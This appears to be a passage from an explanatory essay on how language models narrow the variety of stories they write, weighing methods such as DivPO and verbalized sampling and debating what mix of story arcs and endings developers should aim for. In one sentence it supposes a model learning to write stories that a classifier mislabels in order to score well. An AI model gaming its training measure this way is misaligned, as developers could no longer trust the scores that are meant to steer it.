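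The same method could reduce the problem if developers defined "unusual" by a story's arc instead of its wording. Lanchantin and colleagues designed DivPO to accept any measure of variety, although they did not test one based on plot. A classifier could label the arc of each high-scoring story, and DivPO could prefer the rarest arc. The labels would have to be reliable, because the model might otherwise learn to write stories that the classifier mislabels as tragedies. Because developers can't list every feature that matters, stories might also become alike in some feature they did not label, such as who gets rescued.

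### What should developers aim for?

One possible target is for models to tell each kind of story as often as human writers do. If 24% of film synopses follow one of the two falling arcs, then 24% of a model's synopses would too. Verbalized sampling roughly aims for this, since it tries to recover what the model learned from human text. But human writers differ a great deal, as shown by the gap in emotional charge between *The New Yorker* and StoryStar. Copying them would also preserve their stereotypes, and the people stereotyped would have good reason to object. A parent who wants a bedtime story could object too, because films for adults are a poor guide to how often bedtime stories should end badly.

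Even the right frequency for repeating names is unclear. Mozo Quesada and colleagues' strictest method repeats names less often than human fiction does. They recommend it for removing the names a model overuses, but suggest a milder setting for natural rates of repetition.

Another target is whatever the user asked for. This is easy to defend when the user specifies a tone or plot, but "write a story" specifies neither. If the model guesses what most people would like, it may return to pleasant stories, since readers in West and Potts' study tended to prefer pleasant poems. Writers and critics could object to the combined effect of millions of such guesses. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each user benefits from the model's help while the overall range of stories narrows.

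Developers could also choose how often each kind of story appears. Lanchantin and colleagues come close to this, because they want all high-reward answers to have similar probabilities. If Tian and colleagues' seven story arcs were equally common, 43% of stories would end badly, since three of the seven arcs do. Many users would dislike that, and the figure depends on an arbitrary choice of categories. Liu, Muston and colleagues would object to any single standard for a good story. They point out that soothing bedtime stories aren't suspenseful and that stories about genocide aren't entertaining.

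A reasonable compromise would be for the model to follow whatever guidance the request gives and vary the rest in proportions the developer chooses. A parent who mentions bedtime would always get a gentle story, but not always one about a lighthouse. Someone who asked for "a story" twenty times would get a few with unhappy endings, and the developer would have to decide how many.
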